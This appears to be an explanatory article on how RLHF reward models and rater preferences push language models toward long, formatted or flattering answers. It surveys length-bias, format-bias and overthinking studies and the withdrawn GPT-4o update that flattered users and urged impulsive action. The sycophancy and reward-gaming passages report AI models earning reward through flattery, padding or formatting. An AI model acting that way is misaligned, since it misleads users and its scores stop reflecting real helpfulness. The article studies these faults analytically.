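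Training can make a feature less common even when raters usually prefer answers that have it. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user and the other half are ten different corrections, all equally common. Raters prefer the flattery to nine of the corrections 60 percent of the time, but prefer it to the tenth only 1 percent of the time. Overall, they choose the flattery in 54 percent of these comparisons. Yet even at β = 1, training would reduce flattery from 50 to about 9 percent of answers, because the tenth correction gets a much higher reward than the other answers. In the same way, one excellent short answer could outweigh a general preference for long ones, provided that the starting model sometimes writes it and the reward model scores it highly.

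Shapira and colleagues tested whether selecting answers for higher reward makes them agree with the user more often, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers rose, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward model had learned to favor it and less common on the rest.

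### Rewarding nothing but length

Researchers have also checked how much of the improvement from RLHF comes from length. Outputs were already known to get longer after RLHF when Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons for *A Long Way to Go*. Human raters had labelled only the first set, WebGPT, which contains long answers to open questions. The labels in Stack came from upvotes on technical forum posts, and a program assigned those in RLCD based on how it had prompted the model.

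The researchers trained one version of each model with an ordinary reward model and another with a formula that considered only length:

> reward = 1 − |length ÷ target length − 1|

For WebGPT, the target length was 156 tokens. An answer of exactly that length earned a reward of 1, and an answer half as long earned 0.5, regardless of content. OpenAI language models, prompted to imitate human raters, then compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting model.

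| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the training data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between learned reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before → after ordinary RLHF | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Wins against the starting model, ordinary reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
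| Wins against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, ordinary RLHF beat an even split by 8 percentage points, and training with a reward that ignored the content of the answers beat it by 6. On the other two datasets, this reward did at least as well as the ordinary one. For the fourth row, the researchers grouped answers by length into bands of 20 tokens and measured how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT it hardly rose, so nearly all of the extra reward came from longer answers.

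The simulated judges may themselves favour length, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, but length can't fully explain the wins. When the researchers had the starting WebGPT model write eight answers and kept the longest, the results averaged 141 tokens and won only 48 percent of comparisons. The model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56 percent. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the model reached its target length by adding description. Rewarding length alone may therefore have improved the answers somewhat, which makes a win rate of 58 percent poor evidence that a reward model has learned what raters value.

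The first two rows show that much of the exaggeration came from the reward model. Raters of the WebGPT answers preferred the longer one only 55.7 percent of the time, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models' confidence stayed low on most comparisons throughout training. Most of their confident predictions favoured the longer answer, including many that were wrong. Length is easy to detect, whereas raters' other reasons for preferring an answer probably varied from prompt to prompt.

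This fault differs from the one in the 60-to-98 percent calculation, where the reward model was accurate. Both can occur together, when the reward model overestimates a mild preference for length and reinforcement learning then amplifies that overestimate.

Singhal and colleagues also tripled the penalty, from 0.04 to 0.12. Average length after training fell from 230 to 120 tokens on WebGPT, barely changed on Stack, and rose slightly on RLCD. The formula roughly explains these results. At 0.12, a preference of 55.7 percent becomes 87 percent, but one of 63.1 percent still becomes 99 percent, so RLCD had less room for improvement. On Stack, the answers were already close to the maximum length the experiment allowed.

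### A few biased comparisons

A preference doesn't have to be common in the data for a reward model to learn it. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested this with bold text and lists. For each format, they removed every comparison that contained it from a training set, then added a small number of pairs in which the two answers were the same except that the preferred one used the format. They trained reward models on these mixtures and tested them on 200 new pairs that also differed only in format.

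| Biased comparisons added | Reward model prefers bold text | Reward model prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Fewer than one comparison in 100 was enough to give the reward model a strong preference for either format. The test was designed to make this easy, though, because the added pairs all favoured the same format and differed in nothing else, and the rest of the data contained no examples to contradict them. Ordinary comparisons are much messier, and the choices of a few raters who like lists would normally be partly offset by those of raters who don't. The result is more worrying for rare features. If only a handful of answers contain emojis and the same two raters judge most of them, those raters may decide how the reward model treats emojis everywhere.

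The reward model preferred bold text in 57.5 percent of 200 test pairs, even with no bold examples in its training data. With so few pairs, this could be partly chance, but the reward model also began as a chat model and may already have had the preference.

Zhang and colleagues then used the reward models to train language models. Direct preference optimization made bold text and lists more common in a Llama model that already used them heavily, even with the reward model trained without biased comparisons. The increase was larger with methods that generate and score new answers during training. One round of such training on 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as a single pass over 60,000, and further rounds added more. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model can earn reward more easily by changing its format than by improving its content. Adding a list takes a few tokens, whereas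 correcting a misunderstanding may require knowledge that the model lacks.

They also compared human labels with those from GPT-4, which many developers were using instead of human raters. People and GPT-4 both tended to prefer longer answers with bold text and lists, but GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, which people did not. The bias was weaker in a dataset where GPT-4 had first scored each answer separately for qualities such as truthfulness and instruction following.

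### Where reward models depart from people

A model that favors long answers isn't necessarily biased, because people may favor them just as much. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore had reward models and people judge the same pairs of answers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. For each of five features, they had a language model rewrite 100 answers to strengthen that feature and change as little else as possible. For instance, a plain statement about exercise and blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models trained on the same widely used public data.

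| Feature added | Reward models compared with people |
|---|---|
| Lists | Preferred the altered answer about as often, and disagreed on about 15% of pairs |
| Flattery and agreement | Preferred it about as often or slightly less, but disagreed on about 41% of pairs |
| Length | Disagreed on a substantial share of pairs |
| Jargon | Preferred it much more often, and disagreed on more than half of pairs |
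| Vagueness | Preferred it much more often, and disagreed on more than half of pairs |

The reward models' preference for lists mostly matched what people chose, but their preference for jargon and vagueness didn't. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4 percent of the time. When only one contained a list, they chose it 65.5 percent of the time. The slight imbalance in favour of jargon seems to have become a strong preference in the reward models, perhaps because jargon often appears in answers that are good for other reasons.

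The row on flattery shows why an overall rate can mislead. A reward model and a group of people could each prefer the flattering answer in half of all pairs but disagree about which half. Training with that reward model would encourage flattery in some cases where people dislike it and discourage it in others where they don't mind it.

On average across the five features, people slightly favored answers with less of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model favored answers with more of it (+0.36). The experiment used only short English questions and 100 pairs per feature, and rewriting may have made some answers awkward in ways that affected people's choices but not the reward models'. But awkwardness would hardly explain why the reward models were so accurate on lists and so inaccurate on vagueness.

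Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three commercial language models as judges. The models preferred the flattering answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. A developer who replaces human raters with a language model to reduce flattery could therefore end up with more of it, at least with the models of early 2025.

### ChatGPT's long answers

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it said the model was often too wordy and overused certain phrases, such as the reminder that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. The company attributed these problems to over-optimization and to bias in the training data, because "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive".

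Over-optimization means pushing a model so hard towards a high reward that its answers begin to get worse. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. An over-optimized model earns higher rewards even on new prompts, but those rewards no longer correspond to what users want. According to the lecture, a typical symptom is answers that are wordy and confident but no more helpful.

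OpenAI's explanation fits the calculation well, since it combines a mild preference among trainers with strong optimization. But the company published no measurements with it, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Trainers also wrote demonstrations for the model, and these may have been long. Singhal and colleagues' experiments make OpenAI's account more plausible by reproducing the pattern in other models, but they aren't evidence about ChatGPT itself.

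### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second account, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, said that OpenAI had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and that the changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal. The blogger Willison (2025) called the first account "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

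This feedback came from users rather than paid raters. A rater following a guideline can mark an answer down for flattery even if it is pleasant to read, but a user has no guideline and may just be responding to a compliment. Users also voted on one answer at a time, so their votes don't show whether they would have preferred a franker one.

*OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update*, a news report from the time, quotes the company as saying that changes to user feedback, memory and fresher data could together have contributed to the model's sycophancy. Testing failed as well. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI had asked testers to consider tone and style but hadn't explicitly told them to look for sycophancy. Some felt that the model was slightly "off". The company released it anyway because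 users in a trial had responded well, though the model had been trained on much the same kind of evidence.

Shapira and colleagues regard OpenAI's account as consistent with their theory, but they note that most evidence of this kind is observational and can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the training method. They also conjecture that feedback from the person who wrote the prompt should produce more sycophancy than feedback from an independent rater, because that person may favour answers that match their own beliefs. They haven't tested this, but it bears on OpenAI's case because users give thumbs-up votes to answers to their own prompts.

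### Llama 4 on LMArena

In 2025, Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick to LMArena, a public ranking based on votes. It was one of the models that did worse when the ranking controlled for style, so some of its success was associated with its style. Critics could reasonably suspect that Meta had tuned this version to win votes. Zhang and colleagues had warned the year before that models could climb such rankings through format alone.

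The adjustment is evidence about how people voted, but it can't establish how Meta trained the model. The ranking would look the same whether a company arrived at a chatty, emoji-filled style by optimizing for votes, by training on a reward model with the biases that Zhang and colleagues describe, or by deciding that its users would enjoy it.

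## What happens on simple problems

Two careful raters can follow NVIDIA's guidelines to the letter and still disagree about the four correct answers to the shirt question.

### Scoring the four answers

Wang and colleagues told HelpSteer raters to score verbosity against what the user expects, so a rater has to picture a user first. One rater might picture a shopper at the till and another a pupil with homework.

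| Answer | Verbosity, if the user is a shopper | Verbosity, if the user is a pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 0 | 0 |
| One-line answer | 3 | 1 |
| Six-step answer | 4 | 2 |
| Long answer | 4 | 4 |

Both columns are defensible. The first rater can cite NVIDIA's yes-or-no example, in which adding a reason made the answer verbose. The second rater expects a reason, so the same sentence looks short to them. HelpSteer's complexity scale doesn't separate the four answers, because a child or a pupil with some schooling could follow the language in all of them.

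The priority order in HelpSteer2-Preference leaves raters even more room to disagree. All four answers follow the instruction, since the prompt only asks for the new price. Correctness might separate them, because Wang and colleagues rank an incomplete answer below a complete one, and a rater who thinks a complete answer includes the working could mark down the bare number. Formatting comes next, and if the prompt requests no particular format, the better-formatted answer wins. A literal-minded rater could therefore choose the long answer for its headings before reaching clarity, where the guideline penalises needless length. Another rater could argue that formatting has to suit the answer, and that one number doesn't need three headings.

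Three raters might rank the answers like this:

| Rater | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures a shopper | Bare | One-line | Six-step | Long |
| Pictures a pupil | Six-step | One-line | Long | Bare |
| Takes formatting literally | Long | Six-step | One-line | Bare |

In head-to-head comparisons, the six-step answer beats each of the others by two votes to one, although only one rater ranked it first. This result depends on the choice of raters. If a second rater who pictures a shopper replaces the literal rater, the bare answer wins every comparison.

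### What consistent choices teach

If raters always choose the same kind of answer to questions like this one, a reward model will learn to predict their choices, but more than one rule fits those choices. For example, if raters always choose "$68", the reward model could learn to prefer short answers, answers that don't show working, or a bare number whenever the question asks for a number. Distinguishing between these rules requires other prompts.

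Two such prompts show the difference. In the harder one, a loyalty card takes another 20 percent off the sale price and the shop then adds 8 percent tax, for a final price of $58.75. The easier one is to find half of 80.

| Raters always chose | The habit on the harder prompt | The habit on the easier prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The bare answer | A figure with nothing to check | "40", which is fine |
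| The one-line answer | Three calculations in one sentence, cramped but checkable | "80 ÷ 2 = 40", slightly more than necessary |
| The six-step answer | About the right amount of working | Six lines to halve a number |

Always writing out six steps wastes time on easy prompts, but always giving only the answer can cause mistakes on hard ones if the model has no hidden reasoning. A model that has to give the price immediately might add the two discounts together, take 35 percent off, and answer $56.16. The user would have no working to check for the error.

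Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Over-Reasoning and Redundant Calculation of Large Language Models*, found similar behavior on questions easier than the shirt problem. They took grade-school word problems from GSM8K and replaced the final question with one asking for a number the problem already stated. One problem says that a large pizza has 16 slices and then asks how many slices a large pizza has. Llama 2 70B calculated that the buyer could eat 48 slices in a day and never gave the number requested.

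The researchers counted an answer as redundant if it contained a calculation. They then told the models they could skip the steps if the question was simple enough.

| | ChatGPT | Claude 2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a needless calculation | 47.1% | 74.7% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy without a calculation | 96.6% | 98.8% | 87.7% |
| Accuracy with a calculation | 60.7% | 84.8% | 46.3% |
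| Needless calculations, with permission to skip | 25.7% | 40.7% | 54.4% |
| Overall accuracy, before → after permission | 79.7% → 83.6% | 88.4% → 88.5% | 54.5% → 73.3% |

The second and third rows could be misleading on their own. The researchers estimated that about 15 percent of the questions were faulty, and the models may have calculated more often on confusing questions. The last row is better evidence because only the instruction changed. Telling Llama 2 it could skip the steps raised its accuracy by almost 19 points.

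These models are long out of date, but Chiang and Lee's suggested explanation still makes sense. Models trained on worked solutions to mathematics problems write a worked solution for anything that looks like one. A model can learn a more selective rule if its training data contain both worked solutions and direct answers, as the imitators of ChatGPT did with length. It has no such contrast to learn from if every arithmetic question in the data gets six steps.

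### When steps change the answer

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing "$12" before the answer gives it an intermediate result to build on, whereas steps written after the answer can only explain it.

In Chiang and Lee's tests, PaLM, an older Google model, often gave its numerical answer before the calculation. Its accuracy was nearly the same with a calculation (40.6 percent) as without one (40.9 percent).

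Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model from the GPT-3 family on solutions that people had written out in full, and it solved 20.6 percent of the test problems. When they trained the model to give the final answer directly, it solved 5.2 percent. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, so the model trained to answer directly had to do several calculations without writing them down.

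Part of the gap may come from annotations in the written solutions that let the model use a calculator for arithmetic. A model that writes only the final answer cannot use them. Even so, a fourfold difference is large and gave developers a good reason to train on worked solutions.

Step-by-step answers helped on a much narrower range of tasks than many researchers had assumed. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers that had tested models with and without steps. Steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, models averaged 56.8 with steps and 56.1 without.

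Sprague and colleagues' own experiments, on 14 models and 20 datasets, gave similar results. Writing out steps made little or no difference on questions about common sense or reading comprehension. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, as much as 95 percent of the improvement came from questions with an equals sign in either the question or the model's output. They conclude that steps mainly help models carry out calculations, and that a model does better still if it sets up the problem and passes it to a program that solves it.

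The shirt question contains a percentage, so by this account it is the kind of task where steps help. But the problem also has to be hard enough for the model to get it wrong without them. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) has a set of simple questions and a set of harder tasks that reward more thought. Claude Sonnet 4 got 97.4 percent of the simple questions right without any thinking tokens, so thinking could add at most 2.6 points. It scored 32.1 percent on the harder set. GPT-4o scored 95.3 percent on the simple questions and 9.8 percent on the harder set. Newer models have surely improved on the harder set, but there is little room for improvement on the simple questions.

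*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports similar results outside mathematics. It tests models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. Raising the reasoning effort made no significant difference to scores on the two less complex benchmarks, and long reasoning could make results worse on complex tasks.

A question's difficulty is only a rough guide to whether reasoning steps will help. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), a paper on how to allocate reasoning, reports that the questions with lower accuracy may not be the ones where extra tokens improve accuracy. One plausible reason is that a model can fail a question because it lacks a fact, which more reasoning won't supply.

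If a current model wrote the shirt answer, the steps are almost certainly there to explain the result. A rater may be right to prefer them for that reason, but one who thinks they made the answer more reliable is probably relying on a lesson from 2021 that is outdated for problems this simple.

### Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3

Reasoning models do much of their working out of sight, and on easy questions they often do far more than the answer needs. In the best-known example, from *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked several models to add 2 and 3. On average, the reasoning models used 1,953 percent more tokens than conventional ones, or about 20 times as many.

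QwQ-32B-Preview reached the answer, 5, after 39 tokens but continued to 901, giving 13 solutions in all. It counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction, and converted the numbers into binary and Roman numerals. Chen and colleagues grouped the 13 solutions into seven strategies, so six of them repeated an earlier strategy.

Larger tests showed the same tendency, although less absurdly.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B, conventional | QwQ-32B-Preview | DeepSeek-R1 |
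|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV, elementary school | 166 tokens, 95.6% correct | 742 tokens, 96.9% | 845 tokens, 97.1% |
| GSM8K, grade school | 220 tokens, 92.6% | 773 tokens, 94.8% | 1,056 tokens, 96.4% |
| MATH500, high-school competitions | 553 tokens, 75.4% | 2,408 tokens, 93.0% | 2,704 tokens, 96.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 used about five times as many tokens as Llama on both the easiest and the hardest test. It scored 1.5 points higher on the easiest and 21 points higher on the hardest. The models differ in other ways, so the extra tokens don't explain the whole gain. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a conventional model specialised in mathematics, beat QwQ on GSM8K with well under half the tokens.

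The reasoning models used fewer tokens on easier problems but offered more separate solutions to them. On MATH500, QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions for the two easiest levels and 3.0 for the two hardest. When a response contained a correct answer, the first solution was correct more than 92 percent of the time.

The most recent measurements suggest that the problem persists. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) finds that five reasoning models produce 41 to 52 percent of their reasoning tokens after settling on a final answer. The models use these tokens to check, rephrase and rederive the answer. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (October 2026) reports overthinking rates of 41.1 to 74.4 percent for six models. The rate was highest on MATH500, at 78.8 percent, where the associated difference in accuracy was only 1.83 percentage points. On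 GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the rate was lower but the accuracy difference was 16.98 points.

Researchers can identify redundant tokens only after the model has finished, though. A check that finds no mistake is redundant only in hindsight. This justifies a second look at a competition problem far better than it justifies converting 2 and 3 into Roman numerals.

Most of the evidence also comes from mathematics and science, as *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) points out. That paper extends the measurements to simple questions in other domains, but there is still much less evidence for everyday requests.

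### Replies that run too long

Users have to read the reply, though they may never open the hidden reasoning. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger et al., 2026) measures how much longer replies are than they need to be when a short one is enough. Its benchmark, YapBench, has 304 prompts. Some are too vague to answer, such as "help" or "42", and others ask for a single fact or one line of code.

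For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest reply that they considered correct, clear and sufficient, and removed or rewrote prompts on which they kept disagreeing about it. The score for a reply is

> excess = max(0, characters in the reply − characters in the shortest sufficient reply)

If "$68" is the shortest sufficient reply to the shirt question, the bare answer has an excess of 0, the one-line answer 52, the six-step answer about 240, and the long answer about 490.

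Borisov and colleagues took each model's median excess for each kind of prompt and averaged the three medians into an overall index. They tested 76 models, including these:

| Model | Vague input | Single fact | One line of code | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
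| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 | 426.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the table, was the most concise of all 76. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, but the correlation between release date and the index was only 0.21. GPT-5 gave nearly minimal answers to factual questions and long ones to vague input, a difference that a single average doesn't show. The figures describe the start of 2026, and developers have since replaced most of these models.

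The benchmark doesn't check whether replies are correct, because Borisov and colleagues chose prompts that almost any model should get right. A low score therefore means only that the replies are short. The baseline also assumes an answer to the question that divides raters. By treating "Jupiter" as a sufficient reply to someone who asks which planet is largest, the researchers presume that the user wants only the name.

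### Separating the causes

Long replies and long hidden reasoning may have different causes. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) lists three possible causes of long hidden reasoning, and raters' preference for thorough-looking answers is not among them. The three are a fault in a particular reinforcement-learning recipe, a habit that comes from the data, and something inherent in how developers train reasoning models.

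The evidence that raters' preferences make models' visible answers longer is strong but indirect. People often choose the longer of two answers, and the length-only training described earlier produced about the same win rates as an ordinary reward model. Borisov and colleagues consider their factual results consistent with a preference for answers that look thorough. But they tested finished models and couldn't trace any model's wordiness to its training.

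Chiang and Lee came closer to testing this by pairing ChatGPT's long answers to their trivial questions with correct one-sentence answers and having GPT-4 and ChatGPT choose between them. Both models favoured the long answer when the two answers were correct. When the long answer was wrong, ChatGPT still consistently chose it, and GPT-4 did so in 34 percent of cases.

No human rater judged these pairs. Chiang and Lee used the two models as stand-ins for reward models they couldn't access, and found the long answers unhelpful themselves because the number was hard to find. A person might well have chosen the short one. To support the claim about raters properly, someone would have to collect human choices between correct answers to easy questions, train a model on them, and measure how long its replies became.

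Demonstrations are another possible cause of long replies. Cobbe and colleagues told the people who wrote GSM8K's problems and solutions to explain their work as much as possible. That was sensible for teaching a weak model arithmetic, but a model that copies those solutions also copies their length, even if no rater compares two answers.

Hidden reasoning can grow long even when no human judges the output. In the typical set-up that *Shorter but not Worse* (2025) describes, a program rewards only the final answer, so a correct answer gets the same reward whether the model stops after 39 tokens or continues to 901. If the extra checking raises accuracy from 97 to 98 percent, it adds 0.01 to the average reward. Because length carries no penalty, training favours longer reasoning even when the benefit is this small.

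The choice of training problems adds to this. Developers often discard the easiest ones to save computing time, because a model that gets every attempt right has little to learn from them. The remaining problems are mostly medium or hard and need long reasoning, so the model gets very little practice at stopping early.

Several results support this account. In OpenAI's study of legibility, described earlier, solutions grew longer when only the final answer earned a reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examines models' internal features during this kind of training. Training on easy problems strengthened features linked to short, direct calculation, while training on hard ones strengthened features linked to wordy connecting phrases. Each experiment in that paper used a single training problem, so the results may not apply to training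 on thousands.

*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, compares training with and without a preference for shorter correct solutions. The preference applied only to questions the model already answered reliably. Both versions received similar rewards, but the one trained with the preference wrote much less, so the extra reasoning evidently added little reward.

Demonstrations can also teach a model to produce long hidden reasoning. According to the *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), selecting examples with long reasoning teaches a model to write openings such as "Alternatively" more often, and these lead to still more reasoning. A developer who keeps only the longest examples because they look thorough would therefore lengthen the model's reasoning, even without human raters or a reward.

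YapBench offers some evidence that the length of a model's reasoning and the length of its visible reply can vary separately. Borisov and colleagues counted only the visible reply and tested 14 models with reasoning both on and off.

| Model | Visible excess, reasoning off | Visible excess, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 89.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 99.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285 | 278.7 |
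| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 426.2 | 215 |
| Qwen-Plus | 267.3 | 800.3 |

For nine of the 14 pairs, the index changed by less than 10 characters. The second column is not higher almost everywhere, as it should be if long reasoning routinely led to long replies. DeepSeek's replies became much shorter with reasoning on, and Qwen-Plus's became much longer, so the effect depends on the model. In some of the nearly identical pairs, the reasoning switch may have had no effect.

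Two models in the same benchmark responded very differently to the prompt "1". Olmo 3.1 32B, a reasoning model, generated several hundred words of hidden reasoning about what the user might want, then replied "How can I help you? Ask me anything!" DeepSeek-V3.2 reasoned in two short paragraphs that it should be "helpful and engaging", then told the user that 1 is the multiplicative identity. Most of Olmo's excess was in its hidden reasoning. DeepSeek's reply looks more like the result of a learned idea of what a helpful reply contains, although reasoning text is weak evidence of what produced an answer.

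The separation can't be complete, because one model produces both texts. When a reward model scores a reply highly, training also makes the reasoning that led to it more likely, even though no rater has read that reasoning. If raters prefer replies that consider every angle, the model may learn to consider every angle before it replies. A developer could measure this by training each of four copies of a model differently, using rater preferences, rewards for correct answers, both or neither, and then counting the visible and hidden tokens each copy produces on easy prompts. None of the experiments above includes that comparison.

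### Pupils and accountants

Unnecessary hidden steps make the user wait and cost the developer money, but otherwise affect everyone the same way. Whether a visible step is unnecessary depends on the reader. A step that an accountant doesn't need when confirming a figure may help a pupil answer the next question in an exercise.

HelpSteer's complexity scale measures only vocabulary and sentence structure, and raters have no separate place to record how much the reader has to fill in. "80 × 0.85 = 68" contains no difficult words, so it would score as low as the six-step answer, which is much easier for a beginner to follow.

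When the prompt gives no clue, the best answer depends on how many users of each kind there are and what a mistake costs them. Suppose the one-line answer costs an accountant two seconds of extra reading, while the bare answer costs a pupil 20 seconds to ask for the working. If p is the share of pupils, the one-line answer saves time overall when

> 20p > 2(1 − p)

That is true if more than one user in 11 is a pupil. The times are invented, but the imbalance seems realistic, since skipping a short explanation is quicker than requesting a missing one. The same reasoning supports the six-step answer less, because it takes longer to skip and helps only pupils who couldn't follow the single line. A needlessly long answer can also mislead a beginner because, as Chiang and Lee warn, it can make an easy question look hard.

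Reasoning models allow a better compromise because they no longer have to write out the steps before the answer. Such a model can write "$68 (15% of $80 is $12)", which gives the accountant the answer immediately and still shows the pupil how to get it.

If the user adds "show the working" or "just the number", nobody has to guess how much detail they want. Borisov and colleagues plan to extend YapBench with teaching and other tasks where detail is useful, to guard against rewarding brevity for its own sake. With only the current prompts, a model could earn a perfect score by always giving the shortest possible answer, even to a pupil who needs to see the working.

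## Ways to change what the model learns

A developer who wants a model to explain more, or less, can change the labels, the reward, the grading criteria or the finished model's settings. Any change that discourages padding can also discourage useful explanation, so it matters what researchers measured besides length.

### Predicting five scores

HelpSteer's raters score helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity separately. To train a reward model on these scores, Wang and colleagues gave a language model a new final layer that turns its internal representation of an answer into five numbers, one per scale. Training reduces the squared error of the predictions:

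> loss = average over the five scales of (predicted score − raters' score)²

Suppose raters gave the one-line shirt answer 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and 1 for complexity and verbosity, and the model predicts 3.5, 4, 4, 1 and 2, in that order. The squared errors are 0.25, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the loss is their mean, 0.25, and most of it comes from the verbosity error.

Reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so the developer has to combine the five predictions, for example like this:

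> reward = helpfulness − 0.1 × verbosity

If the model predicts a helpfulness of 3.7 and a verbosity of 1 for the one-line answer, and 3.8 and 4 for the long one, the long answer scores higher on helpfulness alone. But if the combined reward subtracts 0.1 times verbosity from helpfulness, the long answer scores 3.4 and the one-line answer scores 3.6. The developer can change the weight on verbosity at any time without asking raters for new labels.

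In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues compared this model with one trained only on the helpfulness scores. They used RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the better answer higher.

| Trained on | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
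| All five scales | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |

The extra scores didn't help overall, but they helped slightly on Chat-Hard, which contrasts good answers with great ones and so comes closest to a choice between two correct answers. All the gaps are small, and the two models were trained with different learning rates.

The result is weak evidence against separate scores, because RewardBench doesn't test the tasks they are meant for, such as picking the shorter of two good answers or the one that suits an executive rather than an engineer. The helpfulness-only model also reflects length, since raters could lower an answer's helpfulness score if they disliked its length.

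Wang and colleagues point out that a single score is simpler to use because there are no weights to choose and no conflicts between objectives. Five scores are easier to interpret, so a developer could, for example, discard demonstrations with a predicted verbosity above 3. That isn't possible with a model trained on comparisons, because its scores are meaningful only relative to those of other answers to the same prompt. Rewards from the team's best comparison-trained model ranged from −33.50 to 2.654.

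Developers can get more information from comparisons by using how strongly the rater preferred one answer. Wang and colleagues multiplied the usual loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", which raised the RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7. NVIDIA's guidelines reserve "slightly better" for minor differences and matters of taste, so this weighting gives taste less influence than correctness. But it makes no difference on a prompt where every preference is slight, because multiplying every loss by the same number doesn't change which reward gap is best.

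Raters' written reasons were less useful than one might hope. A model trained to write a justification before choosing an answer scored 88.1, while a similar model trained only to pick the better answer scored 90.0.

NVIDIA's tie-break in favour of shorter answers did not keep the final model's answers short. When the team trained Llama 3.1 70B with its best reward model and the reinforcement-learning algorithm REINFORCE, the average answer grew from 1,729 to 2,200 characters. Training with direct preference optimization on the same comparisons instead shortened it to about 1,500. The REINFORCE model scored much higher on quality benchmarks, including one that adjusts for length, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the extra text was meaningful.

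### Subtracting length from the reward

A more direct remedy is to charge for every token:

> adjusted reward = reward − α × length in tokens

The number α sets the price. In this invented example, α is 0.005.

| Prompt | Answer | Reward | Tokens | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the shirt | One-line answer | 1.2 | 20 | 1.10 |
| Price of the shirt | Long answer | 1.5 | 130 | 0.85 |
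| Why does 15 percent off mean multiplying by 0.85? | "Because 1 − 0.15 = 0.85" | 0.5 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Why does 15 percent off mean multiplying by 0.85? | Full explanation with an example | 1.0 | 140 | 0.30 |

The correction reverses the ranking for both prompts. This is the intended result for the first, but for the second it means that a pupil who asked for an explanation gets an equation instead. If the useful amount of text differs between the two kinds of prompt, no single value of α can be right for both.

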